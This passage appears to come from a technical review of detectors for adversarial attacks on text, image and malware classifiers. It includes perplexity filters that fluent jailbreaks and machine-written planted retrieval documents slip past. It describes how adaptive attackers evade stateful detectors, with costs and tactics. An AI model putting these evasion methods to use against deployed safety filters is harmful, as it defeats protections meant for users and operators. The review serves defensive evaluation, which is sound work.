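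*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) proposed robust density estimation (RDE), which examines the features that the classifier computes just before it chooses a label. RDE scores these features much as the Mahalanobis score does for images, but it measures distance to the predicted class and estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class.

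BERT has 768 such features, many of them nearly redundant, which makes the inverse of the covariance matrix unstable. RDE therefore reduces them to 100 with a non-linear form of principal component analysis. Unusual training texts can also distort the mean and covariance, so RDE estimates both from the most tightly clustered part of the training data, which is a little over half of it by default. RDE needs no examples of attacks, whereas FGWS uses some to decide which words count as rare.

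Yoo and colleagues compared both methods with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. The table gives the percentage of adversarial reviews that each method detected when it also flagged 10% of normal ones. The BAE attack uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context, and strict TextFooler adds the tighter limits on changes in meaning that Morris and colleagues proposed. The median length is 161 words for the long reviews and 16 for the short ones.

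| Attack | Reviews | Perplexity | FGWS | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | long | 48.7% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Strict TextFooler | long | 24.5% | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| PWWS | long | 37.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| BAE | long | 27.0% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
| TextFooler | short | 31.7% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| PWWS | short | 29.2% | 79.9% | 54.3% |
| BAE | short | 22.2% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

FGWS does best against PWWS, probably because the WordNet synonyms that PWWS uses include many uncommon words. It does worse against BAE and strict TextFooler, whose replacements are less conspicuous. RDE does not have this weakness, probably because an attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text's features between the two classes however natural its words are. Honest reviews with mixed opinions may also have features between the two classes.

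A false-positive rate of 10% would mean 100,000 false alarms per million normal texts. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, as in the earlier AUROC calculation, RDE would detect about 48% of the long reviews altered by TextFooler and about 11% of the short ones at a false-positive rate of 0.2%. An attacker who knows about RDE can make it less accurate, and one with full access to the classifier can evade it, though the altered texts become clumsier.

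The benchmark contains only successful adversarial examples, so it does not show whether RDE would detect the many failed queries that come before each one. Some of the examples may also be useless to an attacker because they change the meaning of the text. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) found that up to 70% of examples from text attacks should be discarded for this reason. Reassuringly, RDE's detection rate rose against strict TextFooler, which sets tighter limits on changes in meaning.

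*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) replaces the normal distribution with a measure of how central a text's features are among those of the training data, and reports better detection. It also argues that attackers cannot easily compute gradients through this measure. That would hinder an attacker who has the detector's parameters, but query attacks do not use gradients.

### Why garbled text stands out and fluent text does not

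A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with N tokens is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Suppose each word is one token and a nine-word review has a perplexity of 20. If an attacker replaces one word with a synonym whose probability is 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 31. In a 161-word review with the same initial perplexity, five such replacements raise it only to 23, because the other 156 words dominate the average.

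In garbled strings, by contrast, nearly every token is improbable. Adding 20 tokens with a probability of 1/100,000 each to the nine-word review raises its perplexity to about 7,100.

Measured perplexities show the same contrast. In Enhos and colleagues' experiments, the eight earlier attacks raised a review's perplexity by 15 to 42 on average. Ordinary wording varies by far more than that. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities from about 5.6 to 320 for plainly worded requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. Adversarial prompts from a method that writes fluent text ranged from 12 to 270. Most of those from GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens without regard to readability, exceeded 6,000.

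A threshold just above 320 would therefore stop most of the garbled prompts and none of the fluent ones. Lowering it to 100 would catch some of the fluent prompts, but also any legitimate requests between 100 and 320.

### Perplexity filters for prompts

Most perplexity filters for large language models are meant only to stop strings such as GCG's. A filter can fail even at this if it averages over a long prompt. In the example above, the 20 garbled tokens at the end of 500 ordinary ones would raise the perplexity only from 20 to 28. A windowed filter avoids this problem by computing perplexity over short stretches. A window covering just the 20 garbled tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000.

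*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The filter's perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, including the 346 in which the jailbreak had succeeded. The paper calls this a failure of deployment, not design, because the filter's designers had warned that it does not work on prompts written by people.

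Attacks can have lower perplexity than legitimate text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity as a way to detect adversarial documents planted among those a language model consults before it answers. The AUROCs were 54.8% and 76.0% for two collections of general questions, but only 19.7% for a collection of financial texts. This means that if one clean and one adversarial document were drawn from the financial collection, the clean one would have the higher perplexity about four times out of five.

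The clean financial texts had a mean perplexity of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9. The adversarial texts had a mean of 11.4 and a standard deviation of 1.9, because a language model had written them in predictable prose. Flagging low perplexity instead of high would not help, since it would remove the most fluent legitimate documents. It would also produce more false alarms as more customers use language models to write or polish their texts.

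### Legitimate text with high perplexity

Code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a filter may therefore wrongly flag many harmless prompts, and that there may be no single threshold or window size that suits every topic. Shorter windows make false flags more likely. A long email containing one tracking link may have ordinary perplexity overall, but the window that covers the link will have high perplexity.

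Other languages can cause the same problem. A model trained mostly on English predicts Finnish or Swahili less well, so it may give ordinary sentences in those languages a high perplexity. The size of the effect depends on the model, and the tests on AdvBench and the financial texts do not measure it because both collections are in English. Poetry, legal clauses, slang and lists of part numbers can be hard to predict for similar reasons.

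One way to avoid false alarms is to set the threshold just above the highest perplexity in a sample of legitimate prompts, as *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did. The most unusual prompt in the sample then determines the threshold. If that prompt were a table of product codes with a perplexity of 8,000, the filter would let through many of the garbled strings it was meant to stop. Setting the threshold at the 99.8th percentile limits the influence of any one prompt, but the 0.2% of legitimate prompts it flags will mostly come from customers who send code or write in a less common language, and the same customers will be flagged repeatedly.

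Separate thresholds for prose, code and each major language would spread the false alarms more evenly. But the defender would then have to identify the type of text first, and an attacker may be able to disguise a garbled string as code to get its more lenient threshold.

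## Running the same test across domains with adaptive attackers

So far, the results for images, malware and text come from separate experiments. Blacklight stopped every attack on images, MalProtect limited attackers' success rate on malware to about 20%, and RDE detected 96.6% of the long reviews that TextFooler altered. These figures cannot show which kind of data is easiest to protect, because the attackers, false-positive rates and measures of success all differed.

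### What a fair test holds equal

A detector that flags more queries stops more attacks, so a fair test sets the same false-positive rate in every domain. Each domain usually needs its own threshold, tuned on its legitimate traffic.

The test must also give attackers in each domain equal knowledge of the detector and the same kind of classifier output. A text attacker who sees confidence scores has an easier task than an image attacker who sees only labels.

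Attacks in different domains can need very different numbers of queries, so an equal query budget can favour one domain. A budget of 100,000 queries is about 88 times what TextFooler used on long reviews in Jin and colleagues' tests, but only twice the median for Ilyas and colleagues' targeted ImageNet attack with access to only the top label and its score. Reporting success rates at several budgets avoids favouring either domain. The number of accounts also matters, because a detector that keeps a separate history for each account is much weaker against an attacker with twenty accounts.

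The altered inputs must also be equally valid. Photographs, sentences and programs have no common unit of change, so researchers have to check the finished examples instead, by showing images and texts to people and running programs in a sandbox. They can then compare

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successful examples that keep their meaning or function

An attack that always fools the classifier but breaks 22 of every 50 programs has a valid success rate of 56%.

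### Adaptive attacks on the same detectors

Feng and colleagues came closest to running such a test, and theirs appears to be the only published comparison that covers images, malware and text. They tested Blacklight and PIHA as defenses for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of portraits in which the classifier had to identify 307 people. They also tested IIoT-SDA with a malware classifier for industrial devices and, in a smaller test, Blacklight with a BERT classifier of film reviews.

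The tests on images and malware used six attacks on 100 inputs per dataset, with a budget of 100,000 queries per input. Four of the attacks, including a variant of HopSkipJumpAttack called QEBA, received only labels. The standard version of each attack stopped at the first collision. The adaptive version continued, and it worked because refusals gradually reveal what the detector counts as similar.

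For each pairing, the table gives the best standard result, the range of results for the adaptive attacks, and the average number of queries used by the fastest attack that reached the top of that range.

| Data and detector | Best standard attack | Adaptive attacks | Fastest of the best adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | 0% | 81–99% | NES, 1,540 queries |
| CIFAR-10, PIHA | 29% | 67–99% | Square, 191 |
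| ImageNet, Blacklight | 0% | 38–100% | NES, 10,551 |
| ImageNet, PIHA | 28% | 46–100% | SurFree, 1,892 |
| CelebA-HQ, Blacklight | 0% | 73–100% | NES, 7,719 |
| CelebA-HQ, PIHA | 39% | 70–100% | SurFree, 175 |
| Industrial malware, IIoT-SDA | 91% | 30–100% | Square, 615 |
| Film reviews, Blacklight | 0% | 78% (one attack) | – |

For every combination of detector and image or malware dataset, at least one adaptive attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Boundary Attack succeeded only 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet, but a defender has to plan for the most successful attack. Which attack ranks first in a test of 100 images depends partly on chance. When Feng and colleagues repeated the Blacklight test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, NES's success rate fell from 99% to 96%, and Boundary Attack had the highest rate, at 99%.

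The standard attacks were at a disadvantage because they stopped at the first collision. That does not explain the contrast for Blacklight, because Li and colleagues had let standard attackers continue after each rejection and still none succeeded.

Some of the standard attacks' successes are weak evidence about how well the detector works. Square succeeded on 28% of ImageNet images against PIHA with an average of three queries, which gives a similarity detector almost no queries to compare.

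### Why an image attacker has room to evade Blacklight

The perturbation budget, which was supposed to keep an attacker's images close together, leaves ample room to avoid a collision. An L∞ budget of 0.05 lets each pixel value change by almost 13 of the 255 levels. By the earlier estimate, a random shift of about 1.7 levels is enough to change half of Blacklight's segments on CIFAR-10.

For the label-only attacks, the limit of 0.05 applies to an L2 distance adjusted for image size. If the adjustment divides by the square root of the number of values, the limit allows an L2 distance of 2.77 on a CIFAR-10 image. Shifting every value by 0.05 gives the same distance, so these attackers can change an image by about as much as the other attackers can.

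### Attempted repairs

Feng and colleagues tried the obvious repair, raising Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that two images collide even if up to 70% of their hashes differ. Every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attackers spread their queries further apart. The false-positive rate on about a million small images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%.

The same estimate suggests why the repair achieved so little. A threshold of 0.7 raises the shift an attacker needs from about 1.7 levels to about 2.9, but the budget allows almost 13. A random shift that used the whole budget would leave only about 0.3% of the segments unchanged. To match such images, Blacklight would have to flag pairs that share, on average, less than one hash out of 50, and it would then flag nearly everything.

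Changing Blacklight's settings did not help. Feng and colleagues tried four other combinations of window length and step width, setting the threshold each time to give 0.2% false positives. Every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time, and the best attack against each combination reached 99% or more. They also replaced Blacklight's fingerprints with two established perceptual hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ. The adaptive version of NES succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against PDQ.

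They then combined Blacklight and PIHA on CIFAR-10, so that an attacker had to get past both.

| Adaptive attack | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 90% | 89% |

Every attack except HopSkipJumpAttack did about as well against the pair as against the single detector that resisted it better. The pair behaves like one slightly stricter detector, and an attacker learns just as much from its refusals. It also rejects every legitimate query that either detector would reject, so it has more false positives than either alone.

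### What an adaptive attack costs

Without a defence, NES needed about 900 queries on CIFAR-10. Against Blacklight, the adaptive version needed 1,540. The extra queries add less than a dollar at typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand. The largest increase in cost was about $18, for HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet.

These averages include only successful attacks, which makes weak attacks look cheaper than they are. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p, using q queries on average, and that each failure uses up the budget B. An attacker who moves on to another image after each failure then needs on average

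q + B · (1 − p)/p

queries per success. For NES on CIFAR-10 this gives about 2,550 queries, or at most $4. For HopSkipJumpAttack against Blacklight on ImageNet, which succeeded half the time with 27,620 queries, it gives 127,620 queries, or $128 to $191. A defender who could force attackers to use only label-only, targeted attacks would make them pay considerably more. But an attacker who can accept any wrong label could use SurFree, which also needs only labels and succeeded on 93% of the same ImageNet images with about 1,000 queries.

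The dollar figures exclude the cost of accounts because Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA only reject queries. If a service also closed accounts after repeated rejections, attackers would pay more for the same information.

### Malware as an image-like matrix

Standard SurFree succeeded against IIoT-SDA 91% of the time, using 210 queries on average and causing no collisions. Square succeeded 57% of the time with 120 queries. On images, standard SurFree never succeeded against either detector. Three other things changed along with the data, so this difference doesn't by itself show that similarity detection is much weaker on malware.

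IIoT-SDA is a different detector that compares encodings instead of hashes. Feng and colleagues also used each detector's default threshold instead of matching their false-positive rates.

The malware attackers had a budget of 0.2, four times as large as on images, and a larger budget can make a detector look much weaker without any change of domain. In Li and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the share of attacks that Blacklight detected from 100% to 40% for both HopSkipJumpAttack and Boundary Attack. A stricter setting, with 0.74% false positives, raised detection to 95% for Boundary Attack but left it at 40% for HopSkipJumpAttack.

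The malware classifier also has only two labels, so there is only one wrong answer and a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one. On images, NES, HopSkipJumpAttack and QEBA had to reach one particular label out of as many as 1,000. This probably explains part of why adaptive HopSkipJumpAttack needed 985 queries on malware and 27,620 against Blacklight on ImageNet.

A more basic problem is that the altered matrices may not correspond to working malware. The classifier receives a program's bytes as a 224 by 224 grid of values, and the attacks changed those values as if they were pixels. Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, point out that such an image must run correctly on a computer, however it looks to a person. Khormali, Abusnaina and Chen (2019), in *COPYCAT*, had already found that standard image attacks do not necessarily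 preserve a program's function.

If the grid holds bytes scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.2 lets each byte change by up to 51. In the classic 32-bit ARM instruction set, "branch if equal" and "branch if not equal" differ in only one byte, which is 10 in the first and 26 in the second. Changing that byte by 16, well within the limit, reverses a decision in the program. Most arbitrary changes to thousands of bytes would make the program crash.

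One of Feng and colleagues' baselines shows how far the test was from real files. It disguised each query by rotating, shifting and zooming the matrix, as one might with a photograph, but a grid of instructions rotated by ten degrees is no longer a program. Queries sent during a search can be broken in this way if the service accepts damaged files and the classifier reads them without running them, but the finished example has to run. The published success rates don't measure how many finished examples would run.

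Attackers have other ways to alter such programs without breaking them. Benkraouda and colleagues insert instructions that have no effect when the program runs, and report a 98% success rate against a classifier that treats programs as images. Padding the end of a file also preserves its function, although the service can remove the padding before classification. Neither method resembles the small changes in Feng and colleagues' test. If an attacker inserts 100 bytes near the start of a file, every later byte moves 100 places, so most of the matrix changes even though the program works as before. Whether IIoT-SDA would score the two versions as similar depends on how well its encoder recognises displaced code.

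The 100% success rates therefore show that an adaptive attacker can defeat IIoT-SDA if it can write any numbers into the matrix. Experiments described earlier give stronger reasons to distrust similarity detection on malware: the attacks on real Windows programs that evaded fuzzy hashes, and Rashid and Such's comparison of three older detectors. Nobody seems to have run Feng and colleagues' attacks on MalProtect.

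### The preliminary test on text

The film-review test comes closest to a controlled comparison between domains because it reused Blacklight, though with word embeddings instead of pixel values. TextFooler succeeded on all 100 texts without a defence and on none with Blacklight. An attack that used refusals as the image attacks did then succeeded on 78%, changing an average of 20% of the words.

With 100 texts, a result of 78% is compatible with a true rate of about 69% to 85%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the altered reviews are valid adversarial examples. Changing 20% of a 161-word review means changing about 32 words, whereas TextFooler changed 14% of the words in Enhos and colleagues' experiments. Feng and colleagues report no human check of the altered reviews and describe the result as preliminary. Morris and colleagues' stricter rules ruled out most of TextFooler's successes,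 so the valid success rate here could be far below 78%. The rate could also rise with a better attack, which Feng and colleagues left to later work.

The result concerns Blacklight's fingerprints, and edit similarity may be a better measure for long texts. If two versions of a review each replace 20% of its words, they differ in at most 40%, so their edit similarity is at least 0.6, which independent reviews would rarely reach. A detector based on edit similarity might recognise queries that Blacklight missed, unless the attacker changed more of the text during the search or paraphrased whole sentences. Nobody seems to have tested this, or to have run an adaptive attack on the detector in *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems*. Its namesake for malware, IIoT-SDA, failed against attackers who adapted to it.

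### Later tests, all on images

Later studies have repeated and extended the adaptive test, but only for images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) ran the same adaptive attacks on up to four datasets, with average success rates of 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. These results support Feng and colleagues' findings, though the study used their published software. The study's own detector, QPA, checks linked groups of queries instead of single pairs, and held the attacks' success rate to 4.08%.

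The study also shows that a measure can transfer poorly even between kinds of image. PIHA's hash needs three colour channels, but black-and-white digits, like malware matrices, have only one. The researchers got poor results when they adapted the hash to the digits, so they left it out of that test.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) examines QPA and two other detectors whose designers had claimed complete resistance to Feng and colleagues' attacks. GWAD, from *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025), analyses how each query differs from the previous one. AdvQDet compares images with a specially trained encoder and answers a flagged query with the label it gave to the closest stored query.

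The claim of resistance held up in the case that Ali and colleagues report in detail. AdvQDet flagged 99.57% of the queries from the adaptive Square attack, which never succeeded. Different tests gave much worse results:

- GWAD's designers had measured changes by L2 distance. Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, the ordinary Square attack succeeded on more than 99% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries. Most of these images exceeded the designers' own limit, but with an L∞ limit of 0.01 the attack still succeeded on 63.7% of images while respecting both limits.
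- Square had a success rate of 1% against QPA under L2 and 32.5% under L∞, even though QPA flagged 98.1% of the L∞ attack's queries. A retuned version reached 59.5%.
- An attack designed to evade AdvQDet succeeded on 21% of ImageNet images in one run, on 39% after nine restarts, and on 75.5% after 21 restarts with a larger budget of 0.09.

Restarts matter because an attacker can try again from a different random starting point each time the defender clears the query history. If each run against AdvQDet had an independent 21% chance of success, five runs would succeed on 69% of images. The measured rate was 34.5%, so some images are much harder to attack than others, and repeated runs help less. If the defender clears the history once a day, 22 runs would take about three weeks.

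Ali and colleagues also found that AdvQDet confused different traffic signs. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, it wrongly matched 90.7% of 30 km/h sign images with images of another class. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 31.8%, but the rate for the 80 km/h sign was still 72.6%. A customer whose image is wrongly matched receives another sign's label. Strong resistance to attacks on varied photographs therefore does not carry over to images that naturally look alike.

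When the defender randomly cropped and resized each image, the attack's success rate against AdvQDet fell from 75.5% to 49% at the largest budget. The attackers recovered some of the loss by using more queries. In a single run at a budget of 0.05, their success rate rose from 11% to 17%.

Given these experiments, a cross-domain test should also let attackers restart after the history is cleared and should use more than one measure of distance. Varying the measure means trying different kinds of edits, such as paraphrase as well as word substitution for text, or inserted code as well as changed features for malware.

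### What the published comparison allows

The table compares the conditions in Feng and colleagues' experiments on detectors that reject queries. The last column shows where the conditions were close enough for a comparison.

| Condition | Images | Industrial malware | Text | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs attacked | 100 per dataset | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Attacker's method | learns from refusals | learns from refusals | learns from refusals, preliminary version | roughly |
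| Query budget | 100,000 | 100,000 | none given | images and malware |
| Detector | Blacklight, PIHA | IIoT-SDA | Blacklight with word embeddings | images and text, in part |
| Query history | shared by all accounts | separate for each account | shared by all accounts | images and text |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% for Blacklight on small images | not matched to images | none given | no |
| Possible wrong labels | 9 to 999 | 1 | 1 | malware and text |
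| Size of change | limit of 0.05 | limit of 0.2 | 20% of words on average | no |
| Evidence that the result is valid | small change to pixels | none that the program runs | none that the meaning survives | no |

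## Adding other signals to similarity

Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks work because Blacklight and PIHA compare queries in pairs. The attacker only has to keep each of hundreds of queries just far enough from its nearest stored neighbour to avoid a match. Three newer detectors analyse a whole sequence of queries instead. One adds up moderate similarities, another examines the direction of each change, and the third tests whether the classifier's scores follow a trend.

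### Adding up similarity over a sequence

*Query Provenance Analysis* links related queries into groups and judges each group as a whole. Its detector, QPA, works in five steps:

1. QPA computes the new query's PIHA hashes and finds the stored query that shares the largest proportion of them. This proportion is the similarity.
2. It links the two queries if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The store starts with about 1,000 legitimate queries, and the threshold is the 90th percentile of the similarities between them.
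3. Linked queries form a group. The group's anomaly score is the sum of the similarities on all its links.
4. Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers, looks for groups with unusually high scores. It computes G = (Y_max − Ȳ)/s, where Y_max is the highest score, Ȳ the mean and s the standard deviation. If G is above a critical value, QPA marks that group as suspicious and repeats the test on the rest.
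5. A neural network trained on attacks and legitimate traffic examines the shape and similarities of each suspicious group with more than 15 queries, and decides whether it is an attack.

If an adaptive attacker keeps every query at a similarity of 0.4 to its nearest neighbour, a pairwise detector that flags anything above 0.5 will flag none of the first 101 queries, even though the 100 links between them have a total similarity of 40. A customer who uploads three near-identical photographs has two links of 0.95, for a total of only 1.9, yet the pairwise detector would flag two of the three. But a camera that sends 101 similar stills would total 95, so the neural network has to separate cameras from attackers by the shape of the group. Attack queries spread out around one image, then around the next as the attack advances.

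In tests where attacks made up 1% of the traffic, QPA flagged 96% of attack queries on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack. On frames from videos of faces, its false-positive rate was 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA. The neural network contributed much of this accuracy. In a separate test, removing it raised the false-positive rate from practically zero to 5.29%.

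Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time on average, but on CIFAR-10 Square succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18%, because these attacks sometimes finish within ten queries. The CIFAR-10 results for the older detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, probably come from Feng and colleagues' earlier paper rather than an independent test. All twelve success rates match that paper's figures to the percentage point, which would be very unlikely in a fresh run on 100 images.

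QPA clears its history every 24 hours. Its designers calculate that an attacker who stopped at each detection and resumed the next day would need 333 days, based on an average attack of 6,721 queries. That average includes some very slow attacks. SurFree needed 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA detected it after about 45, so the same calculation gives about four days.

### Examining the direction of each update

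GWAD, the detector that Park and colleagues designed, ignores how close queries are and examines how the sender moves from one to the next. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are successive queries, the updates are δ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and δ₂ = x₃ − x₂, and GWAD computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(δ₁, δ₂) = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖)

About 96% of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries are random variants of its current image, x + u₁, x + u₂, x + u₃, so the updates between consecutive queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so products such as u₁ · u₂ are close to zero. If each uᵢ has length r, the dot product of the two updates is about −u₂ · u₂ = −r², and each update has length of about √2·r. The cosine between consecutive updates is therefore about −r²/2r² = −0.5. NES sends its variants in opposite pairs, x + u₁ and x − u₁, and the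 same calculation gives about −0.71. Park and colleagues measured peaks at both values.

The step size r cancels out, so spreading the queries further apart doesn't change the pattern. The cosines for unrelated photographs should also average roughly −0.5 by the same algebra, but they vary widely. GWAD therefore collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, and a neural network trained on six attacks checks it for narrow peaks.

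GWAD detected more than 99% of the queries from those six attacks, and all queries from two attacks it had not seen in training. It had no false positives on CIFAR-10 or on street scenes filmed from a car. On very similar successive film frames, its false-positive rate was 17.99%, lower than Blacklight's 25.47% but still far too high for a service that receives video.

Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against GWAD. Inserting ordinary images between the attack queries worked much better. GWAD's detection rate stayed at 100% up to 1.5 ordinary images per attack query, fell to about 80% at two, and was practically zero at ten. Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, needed 2,221 queries without a defence. Adding ten ordinary images per attack query brings the total to about 24,400 queries, which cost at most $37 at the prices given earlier.

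If GWAD examined all traffic on a busy service together, other customers' queries would have the same effect. Tracking each account separately avoids this, but an attacker can then switch accounts before the histogram fills.

Park and colleagues respond with GWAD+, which first discards queries that don't resemble any of the last 100. It compares images by their edges after shrinking them. GWAD+ detected over 99% of attacks even with ten ordinary images per attack query. But if only one query in a thousand came from the attacker, about 90% of attack queries would have no earlier attack query among the last 100, and GWAD+ would discard them unless it kept a longer history. An attacker could also insert edited copies of the target photograph, which would pass the first stage. Park and colleagues' published results cover only inserted images that are ordinary, not such copies.

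### Testing whether scores are correlated

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang use similarity only to select suspicious queries. They had evaded Blacklight by changing one value in every 20, enough to alter nearly all its segments. The first stage of their own detector is harder to probe because each code covers 80 brightness levels instead of 50, the detector rounds some codes up at random, and it compares a random selection of windows. An attacker can't tell whether a query passed because it was far enough from earlier ones or by luck.

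Once a group contains 15 similar queries, the second stage takes the class predicted for the first query and lists the scores that the classifier gave this class for every query in the group. During an attack, these scores should depend on earlier ones, because the attacker uses each answer to choose what to send next. The Ljung–Box test measures such dependence:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores and rₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart. The p-value is the probability of getting a Q at least this large if the scores were unrelated, so a larger Q gives a smaller p-value. The detector flags a group when the p-value is below 0.025.

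If the sum includes only k = 1, scores that fall steadily over five queries, such as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, give r₁ = 0.4 and Q = 1.4. The p-value is 0.24, so the detector would not flag them. A steady fall over 15 queries gives r₁ = 0.8, Q = 11.7 and a p-value of about 0.0006. Real scores are noisier, so the detector waits for 15 queries.

The table shows averages over five attacks, with Blacklight in the same default and tuned versions as before.

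| Dataset | Measure | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-stage detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Attack queries detected | 97% | 67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | False-positive rate | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Attack queries detected | 91% | 54% | 100% |
| ImageNet | False-positive rate | 42% | 0% | 6% |

In its main comparison, the paper reports a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 6% for the new detector, against 97% and 42% for Blacklight, but Blacklight's two figures come from different datasets. The new detector's false-positive rate reached 9% for one attack on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues define the false-positive rate both as the share of benign queries that are flagged and as the share of flagged queries that are benign. Under the first definition, a 6% rate means 60,000 false alarms per million benign queries.

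This experiment also shuffled the camera stills, which would remove any trend in their scores. The earlier test on camera sequences kept the stills in order, and the two-stage detector flagged none of the 100 sequences on either dataset. That is encouraging, but scores from honest users can also follow a trend. The classifier should become steadily more confident as a car approaches a traffic sign, and a fixed camera's scores may drift at dusk.

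### What the adaptive tests cover

All the adaptive tests used images. Independent researchers have attacked QPA and GWAD, and no independent test of the two-stage detector appears to exist.

| Detector | Designers' own adaptive tests | Independent tests by Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| QPA | 4.08% average success, 20% at worst | Square succeeded up to 59.5% of the time under L∞ |
| GWAD | at most 5% success; inserted images defeat detection | ordinary Square succeeded over 99% of the time under L∞ |
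| GWAD+ | over 99% detection with inserted images | none found |
| Two-stage detector | no successes, first stage only | none found |

QPA's evaluation included Square only under L2, and Square was not among the six attacks used to train GWAD. A detector that learns the patterns of known attacks may miss an attack with a different pattern, even if the attacker does not try to evade detection.

The two-stage detector's 0% attack success rate is weaker evidence than it appears. The test used 20 images from each dataset, and no success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 15%. The attacks were also unusually inefficient. The adaptive attacks failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues' versions had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. Even without a defence, HopSkipJumpAttack took 20,000 to 24,000 queries in this test, compared with 1,205 on CIFAR-10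 in Li and colleagues' tests.

A better result is that attackers need more noise than they do against Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version of HopSkipJumpAttack ended up with random shifts of up to 13.7 levels per value, compared with 6.5 for Blacklight. A budget of 0.05 allows only 12.75 levels, which leaves little or no room to evade the first stage. Nobody seems to have attacked the second stage directly, for instance by sending each batch of variants in random order or mixing in similar images whose scores hide the trend.

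### Signals outside images

Adding up similarities should work well for long texts. When TextFooler ranks the words of a 161-word review, it sends 161 near-copies, so the links would add up to about 160. A customer who submits ten corrections of a draft would score at most 10. This is an inference, since QPA was tested only on images. AdvGuard, the chatbot detector described earlier, is the closest tested method, and its false positives show that ordinary follow-up questions can also form groups.

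On malware, the same method would often fail with Jaccard similarity, because a threshold set at the 90th percentile of legitimate similarities could leave an attacker's queries unlinked. It would be better to link queries by a count of shared features, like MalProtect's.

Update directions look even less promising for malware. Park and colleagues explain the pattern by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, which applies to random changes in thousands of pixel values. But the three unrelated programs in the earlier example each have 80 features, and any two share 20, so the cosine between their updates is −60/120 = −0.5. An attacker who adds a different batch of features to the same program each time also gets −0.5 if the batches are equal in size and don't overlap. If the attacker keeps each batch and adds the next, the cosine is 0, as it is for a developer who adds features with every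 release. The detector could only use differences in how much the cosines vary, and would need many queries to measure them.

A defender can test for correlated scores even if customers see only labels, because the classifier still computes its scores internally. The test doesn't work for a system that produces only a yes-or-no answer. For text, the trend may also appear late, because TextFooler first deletes words in turn, and the confidence rises and falls with each word's importance. The confidence falls more steadily once the attack starts to replace words.

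Short attacks are a problem for all these signals. QPA and the two-stage detector need about 15 queries before they can produce a result, and GWAD needs 258 to fill its histogram. McFadden and colleagues' attack on Android classifiers used fewer than eight queries on average. Attacks borrowed from image research can need far more on malware. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports averages of 1,923 queries for HopSkipJumpAttack and 2,847 for Square against a defended classifier, with success rates of 18.7% and 24.3%. A detector tested only on those attacks would have far more queries to analyze than an efficient attacker would send.

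### Changing the answers instead

A defender can also make the returned scores misleading and leave the queries alone, as *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* proposed. But an attacker can respond by reversing the search direction. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) switched direction whenever progress stopped, which reduced one classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) independently found a similar weakness.

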